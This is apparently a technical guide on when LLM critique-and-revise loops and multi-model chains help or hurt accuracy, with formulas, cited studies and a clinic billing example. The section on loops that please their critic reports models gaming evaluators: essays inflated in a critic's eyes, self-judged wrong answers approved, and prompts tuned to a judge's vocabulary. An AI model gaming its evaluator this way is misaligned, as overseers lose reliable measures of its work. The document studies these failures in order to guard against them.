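Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round. The fix rate c is the chance that the round corrects a wrong answer, and the break rate d is the chance that it spoils a right one. The right answers after the round are the ones that survived plus the ones it fixed:

p′ = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that a round of criticism and revision has a probability c of fixing a wrong answer and a probability d of breaking a right one. If c is 0.20 and d is 0.10, the round on average fixes 4 of the 20 wrong answers but breaks 8 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy falls to 76 per cent. If d is 0.02 instead, the round breaks only 1.6 right answers on average, and accuracy rises to 82.4 per cent.

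Accuracy, p, stops changing when a round breaks as many correct answers as it fixes wrong ones. If each round fixes a wrong answer with probability c and breaks a correct one with probability d, this happens when pd = (1 − p)c, or p = c/(c + d). Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and this value by 1 − c − d.

| Break rate (c = 0.20) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Resting point |
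|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.10 | 80% | 76% | 73% | 71% | 69% | 67% |
| d = 0.02 | 80% | 82% | 84% | 86% | 88% | 91% |

The resting point doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. With the rates in the first row, a model that starts at 50 per cent climbs towards 67, and one that starts at 80 sinks towards it. A round helps only if

c/d > p/(1 − p)

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derive this condition independently. The right-hand side is 4 at 80 per cent accuracy and 19 at 95 per cent, so at 95 per cent even a loop that fixed every error would lower accuracy if it turned more than 1 in 19 right answers into wrong ones.

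*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 1,220 of 1,319 right. When it reconsidered its answers, it fixed 27 of the 99 wrong ones and broke 31 of the right ones. Its fix rate was about 11 times its break rate, but with so many answers already right, it needed to be more than 12 times for revision to raise the score. A cap on reasoning length had cut off about half of the first attempts, so the model might revise differently with a higher cap.

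The two rates depend on the pairing and the prompt, and both change when the models swap roles. Reitich gave one model's worked solutions to another, which then solved the same 500 arithmetic problems again. Given Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. Given Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 of 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent, which was only 1.4 points higher than Llama's accuracy alone.

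Adding material to the prompt can also make a model break more working programs during revision. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. With a helper text from Mistral added to the prompt, it broke 100.

### When the rates change between rounds

The resting point depends on c and d staying the same from round to round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict the results of later rounds. They tested the predictions over five rounds with eight models and eight datasets, and report a close fit. However, they repeated the question each round and showed the model only its latest answer. Constant rates are less plausible in a loop that keeps a growing record of criticism.

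The fix rate often falls from round to round because the easy errors get fixed first. Suppose that half of the wrong answers have a 40 per cent chance of being fixed in each round and the other half have no chance. If the loop doesn't make any correct answers wrong, the fix rate is 20 per cent in the first round, 15 in the second and 11 in the third. A forecast based on the first round's rate would overestimate how many errors later rounds fix.

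*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports cumulative success of about 62 per cent after one attempt, 70 per cent after two, 75 per cent after three and 79 per cent after five. Later attempts solved a smaller share of the remaining tasks: 21 per cent on the second, 17 per cent on the third, and about 8 per cent on each of the fourth and fifth. Later plans mostly repeated earlier sequences of tool calls with small changes.

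Stronger models may stop benefiting from extra rounds sooner. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected about 20 per cent of its errors and gained little after the first round, while GPT-3.5 had corrected 68 per cent by the third. Calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. The paper suggests that a model can catch a slip by checking its work, whereas an error in setting up the problem requires a new approach.

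A change in the mix of tasks also changes the average rates. Reitich predicted accuracy after revision to within 0.8 points when the new problems had the same mix of difficulty as the old ones. When all the new problems were at one difficulty level, the average error was 7.1 points. Measuring the rates separately for each level cut the average error to 3.8 points.

### Why false alarms matter

A critic that catches most errors can still be wrong about nearly half of the answers it flags. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that the critic flags 70 per cent of the wrong answers and 15 per cent of the right ones. It flags 14 wrong answers and 12 right ones, so only 54 per cent of its flags are correct. If the model producing the answers improves to 95 per cent accuracy and the critic's flagging rates stay the same, only 20 per cent of the flags are correct.

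The harm depends on how the executor responds to false alarms. If it fixes half of the 14 flagged errors and spoils a quarter of the 12 right answers that were wrongly flagged, the round gains 7 right answers and loses 3. Then c is 7/20, or 0.35, and d is 3/80, or about 0.04. If the executor replaced the right answer with a wrong one after every false alarm, the round would lose 12 right answers and gain 7.

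Reasoning models also raise false alarms about their own work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) studied words such as "wait", which often mark a change of mind, in the model OLMo-3 RL-Zero. At the end of training, these words followed 37.8 per cent of passages without an error. The paper's detection scores imply that they followed about 78 per cent of passages with a planted error. At these rates, if 80 per cent of passages were sound, about two thirds of the markers would be false alarms.

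A model can detect its errors accurately and still fail to correct them. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a planning model learned to mark its own wrong steps. It found 99.2 per cent of them, and 90.5 per cent of its marks were correct, but it produced no more valid plans than before.

### What self-correction achieved without new information

The early results seemed to conflict. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method, one model writes, criticises and revises its own work. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints the original scores. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 on writing dialogue responses, but only from 27.3 to 36.0 on making code faster. The largest gains came on tasks judged by preference, where a response can improve in many ways and there is no single right answer that a revision could replace with a wrong one.

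In 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 191 to 183 when it reconsidered its answers without new information. Reitich points out that these totals don't show how often the model broke correct answers or fixed wrong ones, since it could have broken 8 and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed 9. When the researchers let the model revise only answers known to be wrong, it couldn't break any correct ones, and the score rose to 195.

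The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no study in which prompting a model to criticise itself worked on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning.

In Zhang's tests of 29 open models, the effect of revision varied widely. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a causal reasoning test. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, even though revision made 19 per cent of its right answers wrong. But its accuracy before revision was only 17 per cent, surprisingly low for that model on school maths, so some of the gain may have come from repairing badly formatted or cut-off answers.

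The wording of the request also matters. On the reading questions, Zhang tried five prompts with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, and pressing the model harder to change its answer made more correct answers wrong than it corrected. Liu and Meng report that when the prompt asked for verification first, a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2.

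A separate critic may catch errors that a model misses in its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 non-reasoning models on identical errors, attributed either to the user or to the model itself. The models often corrected the user's error but missed the same one in their own output, a blind spot the study measured at 64.5 per cent. A second model avoids this problem, though it may still share the executor's gaps in knowledge.

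### Good criticism that the executor fails to use

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how well models use near-ideal criticism. When a solver got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini read its attempts, the correct answer and, where available, a full worked solution. It then explained the mistake without giving the answer away, and a filter masked the answer if it still appeared in the feedback. The solver could make up to ten attempts, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in its prompt.

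Only wrong answers went back for revision, so the break rate was zero. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off, whereas a constant fix rate would have kept it rising towards 100 per cent. The researchers estimated how high a solver would score if it used all the feedback. Even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 per cent below that estimate on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, and 3 to 8 per cent below it on GPQA, the science benchmark.

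The solvers included three Llama models and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking. Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify each Claude version's remaining errors on four of the benchmarks. It attributed 62.8 to 100 per cent of them to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96 per cent of the labels they checked. The 100 per cent figures on AIME are weaker evidence because that benchmark has only 30 problems.

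Better criticism did help. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.7 points higher on AIME with detailed feedback than when told only that its answer was wrong. But solvers sometimes returned to the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions, even after feedback had ruled them out.

The researchers mostly ruled out possible explanations for why solvers resisted feedback. Solvers that were more confident at the start did not resist feedback more. Resistance also did not depend consistently on how well known the subject was, measured by Wikipedia page views, or on how many reasoning steps the problem needed. Different models got stuck on different questions. Making the output more random in each round barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped more, but every model still fell short of the target.

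### Revising or starting again

Those tests don't show whether the failed attempts in the prompt were part of the problem. İşcan's *Falsification, Not Exposure* (June 2026) found evidence that they can be, at least for very small code models. The study used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 cases, each a programming task that one of the models had already failed eight times. Every model got four new attempts under each of five conditions. A case counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the public and hidden tests.

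| What the prompt added to the task | Cases solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so each attempt started afresh | 26 |
| The failed code and the test results that it got wrong | 26 |
| Those test results without the code | 15 |
| The failed code and generic advice as a placebo | 11 |
| The failed code alone | 8 |

Showing a model its failed code made success less likely than starting afresh. Adding real test results offset this loss, and comparison with a placebo that had the same layout and number of bullet points suggests that the content of the results mattered. But no kind of feedback beat fresh attempts, even though İşcan had picked tasks on which fresh attempts had already failed. Fresh attempts also used fewer tokens, because the output budgets were equal but the prompts with code and test results were more than three times as long.

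A tie at 26 doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, and in a separate sample of 60 cases the advantage of real test results over the placebo reversed. İşcan limits the findings to small models, Python and tasks the models had repeatedly failed. Larger models can do better. İşcan's review of earlier work cites gains from feeding test results back to them and from training a 33-billion-parameter model to use such results, but also studies in which extra independent attempts matched or beat self-repair for the same amount of output.

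Training the critic can improve both rates. CTRL, a 2025 method for code, trains a critic by rewarding comments that lead a fixed executor to write a program that passes its tests. The trained critic from Gandhi and colleagues, described in the previous section, also helped coding agents. However, it was compared with agents that had no critic, so its gains don't show that criticism works better than spending the same money on another attempt.

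Running the code gives a critic information that the executor lacked when it wrote the draft. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that the executor can still misread an accurate error message and change the wrong part of the program. The method also needs a test of whether the output works, so it can't be used for much ordinary writing.

Making fresh attempts also requires a way to choose among them. Programs can be checked against the public tests, and short answers can be put to a vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) argues for revision in reasoning tasks and combines it with voting. It revises several drafts in parallel and takes the most common answer after each round, so a revision that makes one draft worse need not change the result. Long reports have no obvious equivalent to these tests or votes, which makes revision more attractive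 for them, even if its advantage is harder to measure.

### How a loop learns to please its critic

If the loop keeps whatever the critic scores highest, it can exploit the critic's mistakes instead of improving the work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed this without training any model. GPT-3.5 edited college application essays over five rounds, while another copy of GPT-3.5 scored them and suggested changes. Three people graded each version without seeing the others in its series.

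The critic's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, even when the human scores fell in the last round. When GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop of criticism and revision and not simply from using a model as a judge. The inflation was worst when the writer and critic saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the critic's scores and the human ones was not statistically significant.

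Grammar and punctuation were the only area where human raters agreed with the critic that the essays steadily improved. Their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell. Pan and colleagues suspect that the writer and critic misread the scoring guide in the same way because they were the same model. Scores were less inflated with GPT-4, but the study had only 23 starting essays and never paired different models.

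*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) reports a larger version of the effect in training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers and trained on those judgements. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. The wrong answers also fooled models from other families. A panel of three accepted 55 per cent of them, even though approval had to be unanimous. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers produced the same kind of failure without training.

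Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou had lowered the answering model's accuracy by suppressing its reasoning, while the judge could solve about 93 per cent of the problems concerned. In a real system, a judge that reliable should probably be answering the questions itself. With its reasoning switched on, the answering model was right more than 80 per cent of the time, and the gap between the judge's approval rate and the model's accuracy shrank to about 9 points.

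The same thing can happen when a loop revises a prompt that it will reuse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production defect-finding system in which a new prompt raised a judge's approval of the explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The prompt used vocabulary that the judge rated highly, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. This problem is easier to spot in a prompt, which anyone can read, than in model weights changed by training.

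Cases with known answers offer some protection against misleading evaluator scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy collapsed late in training while the evaluator's scores kept rising. Giving the evaluator true answers for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse. That experiment concerned training, but a builder can also use cases with known answers to monitor a revision loop.

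### When to revise, accept and stop

The builder has to decide both whether to request a revision and whether to use it. Zhang compared keeping every first answer, using every revision, and training a small classifier to choose which answers to revise. The classifier used only information available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | Keep every first answer | Revise every answer | Revise selected answers |
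|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading questions | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal reasoning | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

Selection was valuable in the first case, made almost no difference in the second and was harmful in the third, where it blocked every useful revision. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records are not enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on entirely new data. They are still a good reason to test a selective loop against both simpler policies.

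A round that improves accuracy can still cost more than it saves. Suppose the large model codes 100 of the clinic's notes and gets 80 right, and the classifier acts as the critic with the flag rates above. Checking all the notes costs 100 units, and revising the 26 flagged ones costs 260. The round fixes 7 codes and breaks 3, a net gain of 4. If each wrong code costs 100 units, the round saves 400, slightly more than the 360 spent. If the large model changed correct codes after half of the false alarms instead of a quarter, the net gain would be one code, worth only 100 units, and the clinic should keep the first answers.

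A revision should replace the draft only if it does better on a check that the critic doesn't control. A revised program should pass every test that the draft passed and at least one that the draft failed. The clinic could check a revised code against its written coding rules. For prose, the builder can ask a judge that hasn't seen the earlier rounds to compare the two versions.

The order of the versions can affect that judge. In one of Reitich's tests, a judge chose the first of four answers 79 per cent of the time when the original answer came first, and 67.5 per cent of the time after the answers were shuffled. A builder can run the comparison in both orders and accept the revision only if it wins both times. Too much caution, however, makes the loop pointless. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B could keep or change each of its answers to 1,319 problems, but under the rule for applying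 its decisions, no wrong answers were corrected and no right ones were lost, so its score was unchanged.

*CyberCorrect* (2026) gives some evidence for keeping old versions and stopping early. With simple retries, 22.7 per cent of corrections made the output worse. The paper's system reduced that share to 8.2 per cent. It stops when improvement stalls, detects when the output switches back and forth, and restores an earlier version if a revision does harm.

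A cap of two or three rounds is a reasonable start, because most of the gains in these studies came early. The loop should stop sooner if the output passes a reliable test, the critic repeats itself without adding evidence, or the expected gain no longer justifies another call. If the output still fails at the cap, a fresh attempt without the failed drafts may be more useful than another round. The clinic could send its staff a note that still fails at that point.

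To set these limits, the builder should run the loop on cases with known answers and record c and d separately for each round. Estimating d, the break rate, takes a large sample because breaks are rare. With 80 per cent accuracy and c at 0.20, the loop loses accuracy once d exceeds 5 per cent. If a round breaks 2 of 100 right answers, the true rate could be as high as 7 per cent. If it breaks 10 of 500, the rate is probably below 4 per cent, so the builder can run the round with more confidence.

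## Keeping errors from spreading through a chain of models

In a chain, each model works from the previous one's output, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose each of five stages turns a correct input into a correct output 95 per cent of the time, and no stage repairs an error it receives. The final output is correct with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If a check after each stage catches 60 per cent of that stage's new errors, raises no false alarms and always leads to a repair, each stage adds errors to 2 per cent of cases instead of 5. The probability of a correct final output rises to 0.98⁵, or 90 per cent.

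A single check on the final output would do as well as five earlier checks if it caught the same share of errors. It would repair 60 per cent of the 23 per cent of outputs that are wrong, raising accuracy to 91 per cent. If it caught only 30 per cent, accuracy would be 84 per cent. Early checks are therefore worth adding only if errors become harder to catch, or take more work to repair, as they move along the chain.

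Real stages don't fail independently. The chain is right 95 per cent of the time if all five stages fail on the same difficult 5 per cent of inputs, but only 75 per cent if no two fail on the same input. Later stages may also repair some errors. If each fixes a fifth of the wrong inputs it receives, the formula for rounds of revision gives 85 per cent after five stages. Checks can also miss the same errors, as the judges in Kohli's study did, so adding a second check may catch few more.

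### What gets lost between models

In the clinic's chain, the large model extracts a list of diagnoses from a doctor's note, and the classifier turns the list into billing codes. Suppose the doctor writes "asthma possible, lung test booked", the large model lists "asthma", and the classifier gives the asthma code a probability of 0.97. That probability measures how well the code fits the list, which leaves out the doctor's doubt.

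Most methods for estimating a model's uncertainty assess each output separately. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) points out that a later output can therefore look confident even when the text it builds on is wrong. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that adding another confidence score won't fix this, and proposes passing on a representation taken from the model's internal state. Builders who reach the large model through an online interface usually can't access that state, but they can still pass on more than a score. *LProp* (2026) notes that a score alone leaves out the alternatives a later model would need to revise the decision. For example, "asthma, 60 per cent" is less useful to the next model than "asthma possible, bronchitis also considered, lung test booked". *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes some debate systems in which models state their confidence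 and remaining doubts before a final judgement.

Repetition can also look like confirmation. If three models take a claim from the same source and repeat it, the next model receives one piece of evidence three times. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, give a formula for the effect. If one message leads a model to adopt an error with probability β, then n messages containing the error do so with probability

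1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

With β at 0.4, three messages raise the probability from 40 to 78 per cent, although together they contain no more evidence than one. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that repeated exposure to unsupported claims can make a group of models overconfident.

### How detection declines along a chain

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four general models that writes reports on company accounts, and measured how hard an error is to find at each stage. A Researcher extracts figures from official filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into prose, and a Reviewer checks that the report is consistent. After the Researcher's stage, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, usually by 15 to 40 per cent.

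In Singh and Pawar's example, a company's costs were $63.1 billion, but the Researcher's text gives $71.2 billion. The Analyst derives an 8.3 per cent increase from the wrong figure. The Writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the Reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the reasoning. Singh and Pawar call the error's four successive states raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible.

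They tested two detectors on every stage's output: GPT-4o, which had to judge the text without any sources, and a program that compared numbers with reference figures.

| Text checked | GPT-4o without sources | Program with reference figures | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
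| Reviewer's version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. However, the percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, so errors that had dropped out of the text seem to count as missed. In a later run with a different model and no checks, only 60.7 per cent of the altered figures reached the final report. Some of the fall in detection is therefore probably due to errors that were no longer in the text.

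That later run was part of an experiment on where to put checks. The same kind of number-matching program ran either after each of the first three stages, with its corrections passed to the next model, or once at the end. With checks between the stages, 16.2 per cent of the planted errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4 per cent with the end check. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the choice of detector. But no model came after their end check to correct the errors it detected, so it could hardly do better than no check at all. A fair test of timing would let the end check send the report back for correction.

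They advise builders to put the first check before the Analyst and the next before the Writer, and to skip the one before the Reviewer if money is short. They base this on the share of errors that escaped each check, which was 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent respectively. These figures also seem to use all 346 errors as the denominator, including errors that were no longer in the text. Dividing by the errors still present gives detection rates of roughly 78, 74 and 43 per cent, which is still a decline but a much smaller one.

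The second check found few new errors, but it probably helped to remove ones that the Analyst had kept despite the correction. The first check flagged 75.4 per cent of the planted errors, and all three checks together flagged only 76.9 per cent. If their misses had been independent, they would have flagged about 89 per cent. But the share of wrong figures that remained fell from 70.2 per cent in the Analyst's text, after the first check, to 24.6 per cent in the Writer's text, after the second.

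In 87 of the 266 cases where a check intervened, the wrong figure disappeared but the next model didn't insert the right one. A judge that scored only consistency rated these reports 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with the end check. False alarms were rare, at 1 in 266, because the program had reliable figures to compare with.

### Why reviewers let an error through

A reviewer can't catch an error that is already in everything it reads. Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for combining models, most of which had a reviewer or quality-control role. To imitate an accidental error, they gave one model a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted a model as adopting the error if its output repeated or relied on the notice without rejecting it.

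In five of the six frameworks, every model had adopted the error by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2 per cent had. The descriptions of the reviewers suggest why they didn't stop it:

- In LangChain and MetaGPT, which work as chains, the reviewer reads the documents and code that earlier models produced.
- In CrewAI, the reviewer answers a manager and doesn't read the other workers' messages directly. In LangGraph, it acts only when a supervisor sends it work.
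- In AutoGen and CAMEL, the reviewer reads the whole conversation, including every repetition of the error.

Xie and colleagues don't describe giving any of these reviewers a separate source in which to look up the notice.

The design also made adoption more likely, because the notice was in the first model's system instructions, which developers use to direct a model and which models learn to follow. No model could have known from general knowledge that the notice was out of date. The results therefore partly measure how readily models follow instructions, and an ordinary error in a model's output would probably spread less.

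How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In the two frameworks with a central manager, an error given to the manager reached every model, while one that started with a worker reached 15.9 per cent of models in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph. These systems have four models, so even one model adopting the error should count as 25 per cent. The lower rates suggest that the worker often never passed the error on, perhaps because the manager gave it nothing to do.

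In another test, the error was corrected at step 2, 4 or 6, after the models had produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated text, respectively. Later correction means more work to redo. But the number of contaminated rounds rises with any delay, so it doesn't show that late corrections fail more often.

### Why one study found that errors shrink

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three general models on ten topics, such as DNA and black holes, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. Along the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

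| | Singh and Pawar | Xie and colleagues | Jamshidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting error | Altered company figures | An outdated notice in the instructions | Whatever the first model got wrong |
| What later models read | The previous output | Depends on the framework | The question and all earlier outputs |
| What the researchers counted | Planted figures that reach the final report | Models that adopt the notice | Average score over all claims in an answer |
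| Result without added checks | 60.7% survive | 89 to 100% adopt it | Score falls by about a third |

Model order explains part of the fall. The average scores of GPT-5.3 and LLaMA-3-70B exactly match those for first and third place in the chains, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and LLaMA always third in the main experiment. The fall therefore mixes the effect of revision with the difference between the two models. A separate test tried all six orders. Chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. A single GPT-5.3 answer scored about 0.417, so even when GPT-5.3 gave the final answer, the chain lowered the score by 0.08 to 0.09, which is more than half of the original fall. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 0.789 and 0.791 compared with 0.792.

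The score is an average over claims, so it can improve while many individual errors remain. It can also improve when a model deletes doubtful claims. If 4 of 10 claims are unsupported and the next model deletes 2 of them, the unsupported share falls from 40 to 25 per cent, but the answer contains no new correct information. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one model to the next and found that 54.6 per cent of the transitions were corrections or improvements. Another 15.2 per cent were deletions or cases where a model spoiled or removed a correct claim, and in 28.6 per cent the error stayed the same or got worse.

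Differences in the tasks and the available information probably explain most of the remaining disagreement. A general model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis from memory, and in these chains it could also reread the question, but it can't work out a company's true costs from a report that contains only the wrong figure. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that models overrule a faulty tool most reliably when they have a way to check it. The results also conflict less than they seem to, since about 39 per cent of Singh and Pawar's planted figures disappeared without any checks. But no experiment here kept the task the same and varied only what later models could read, so this explanation is untested.

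### Predicting spread from each model's response

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements of each model in a system to predict how far an error will spread. Its method, REPA, runs the system on the same question with and without a planted error. Another language model scores how much each model's input and output differ between the two runs. REPA uses these scores to estimate how each model combines the messages it receives and how much of a change in its input reaches its output.

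The prediction multiplies these responses along each path through the system and adds up the paths. Suppose that a researcher passes on 0.8 of an error to two analysts. One analyst passes on 0.5 of what it receives and the other 0.75, and the writer passes on 0.4 of the error from each. The predicted effect on the final report is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.40

The full method uses matrices instead of single numbers because it tracks four kinds of error and one kind can turn into another. For example, a wrong fact in the input may lead to an unsupported claim in the output.

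Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements of models, each built from copies of one Qwen model. On new questions, its predictions ranked the test conditions by how strongly they responded to errors, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. A regression directly from the planted error to the final output reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of about 0.23 against 0.25. REPA predicts changes in content, which need not make the answer wrong. A builder could use it to compare layouts, but not to forecast accuracy.

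In the same experiments, factual errors in material that every model read lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 points, while errors given to a single model lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. A shared document or database is therefore worth checking before any model reads it.

Researchers can also use REPA to choose where to add evidence. Giving retrieved documents to one model selected by REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval, with 16 per cent more tokens. On all three Qwen models, this was more accurate and used fewer tokens than giving the documents to the first models in the system. When the researchers disabled one model's role, REPA found the faulty model in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for a method that picked the largest local change.

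### Error amplification in different layouts

Some layouts appear to multiply errors many times over. Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025) compared a single general model with four multi-model layouts, across 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark.

| Layout | How the models communicate | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | They don't, and a program joins their outputs | 17.2 |
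| Decentralised | All of them exchange messages | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | Through a coordinator, with some direct messages | 5.1 |
| Centralised | Through a coordinator only | 4.4 |

The researchers estimate amplification from token records, as the extra work caused by failures of coordination, so a figure of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. When they divide a group's error rate by a single model's, the result is only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, the independent layout succeeded on 37.0 per cent of tasks and the single model on 46.6 per cent, so their error rates were 63.0 and 53.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.18. The models in the independent layout don't read each other's work, so its amplification figure can't measure errors passing between them.

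Amplification also didn't significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the systems (p = 0.658). The type of task mattered much more. The centralised layout scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single model on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. Every layout with several models did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single model on a planning task where each step depended on the last. A coordinator may help contain errors, but these figures don't show that adding one to a chain would make its answers more accurate.

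None of these experiments pairs a large general model with a small fine-tuned specialist in the chain. Singh and Pawar, Yu and colleagues, and Kim, Gu and colleagues use one general model throughout each system, while Jamshidi and colleagues combine three. The rates they report may not apply to the clinic, whose classifier learned from private records and outputs a code instead of prose.

The closest evidence on small specialists comes from Xie and colleagues, who compared a small DeBERTa encoder with GPT-4o mini at checking whether new claims follow from confirmed ones. The encoder was right in 82.7 per cent of cases and GPT-4o mini in 78.8 per cent. These percentages fit a test of about 52 claims, so the difference could be chance. But GPT-4o mini approved about a fifth of the claims it should have held back, while the encoder approved none of them. The encoder also took less than a seventh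 of the time. A small model on the clinic's own computer may therefore be a good checker if it has a reliable text to check claims against.

### Testing a chain with planted errors

A builder can measure these effects directly by inserting a known mistake between two stages and following it to the end of the chain. Many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live system, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that planting them lets builders control and repeat the conditions. The points where a system records messages between models are also natural places to plant errors, according to *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026).

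The clinic should start with several hundred notes whose codes its staff have checked, run them through the chain and save every output. It should then run them again with one error planted in each. Without the first run, the clinic couldn't tell a planted error's effects from mistakes the chain would have made anyway. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses matched runs of this kind for its 275 records of technical faults.

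The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a "possible" diagnosis that becomes definite, a missing "no", or a left knee that becomes a right knee. Large, obvious changes would make the checks look better than they are. Singh and Pawar didn't test changes below 5 per cent, and they expect their checks to catch fewer of these smaller changes.

After each stage, the clinic records whether the error is unchanged, has taken another form, has been corrected or has simply disappeared. A diagnosis missing from the list is not a correction, because the clinic would then fail to bill for it. The saved outputs also allow the clinic to try a check at several points without running the chain again. Suppose that it plants 100 errors in the large model's list of diagnoses and gets these results:

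| Where the check runs | What it reads | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before the classifier | The note and the list | 75 |
| After the classifier | The list and the code | 20 |
| After the classifier | The note, the list and the code | 60 |

The late check is weak here mostly because it doesn't see the note. Each diagnosis in the list should therefore come with the exact words that support it, their place in the note and any doubt the doctor expressed. To protect privacy, the list should quote the cleaned note, and a check that needs the original should run on the clinic's own computer. Singh and Pawar suggest structured messages like this but didn't test them.

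With these results, the clinic should put its main check before the classifier. That check can't catch the classifier's own errors, so a second one after the classifier may still be worthwhile. The clinic should also run both checks on the clean notes to count false alarms, since a critic that flags too many right answers can do more harm than good. For a chain that merges several outputs or saves facts for later use, Singh and Pawar also recommend a check before each merge and before anything enters the memory.

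When a check finds an error, the program should correct the entry itself instead of asking the next model to do so, and then rerun every later stage that used the wrong value. If the program can't find the right value in the note, it should send the case to a staff member.

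## Training each model on the other's outputs

If the clinic trains its classifier on the large model's codes, a mistake made today can affect every similar note next month. The same can happen when a program stores one model's worked answers and puts them into later prompts. Errors spread more slowly this way than in a round of criticism, and they are harder to trace, because the classifier may have learned a wrong code from hundreds of examples by the time someone notices it.

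### From the large model to the small one

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. In a cascade, the escalated cases are the obvious training examples, since the builder has already paid for the large model's answers to them. The clinic can save each escalated note with the code the large model assigned and fine-tune the classifier on these pairs every month. If this works, the classifier escalates fewer notes and the clinic's bill falls.

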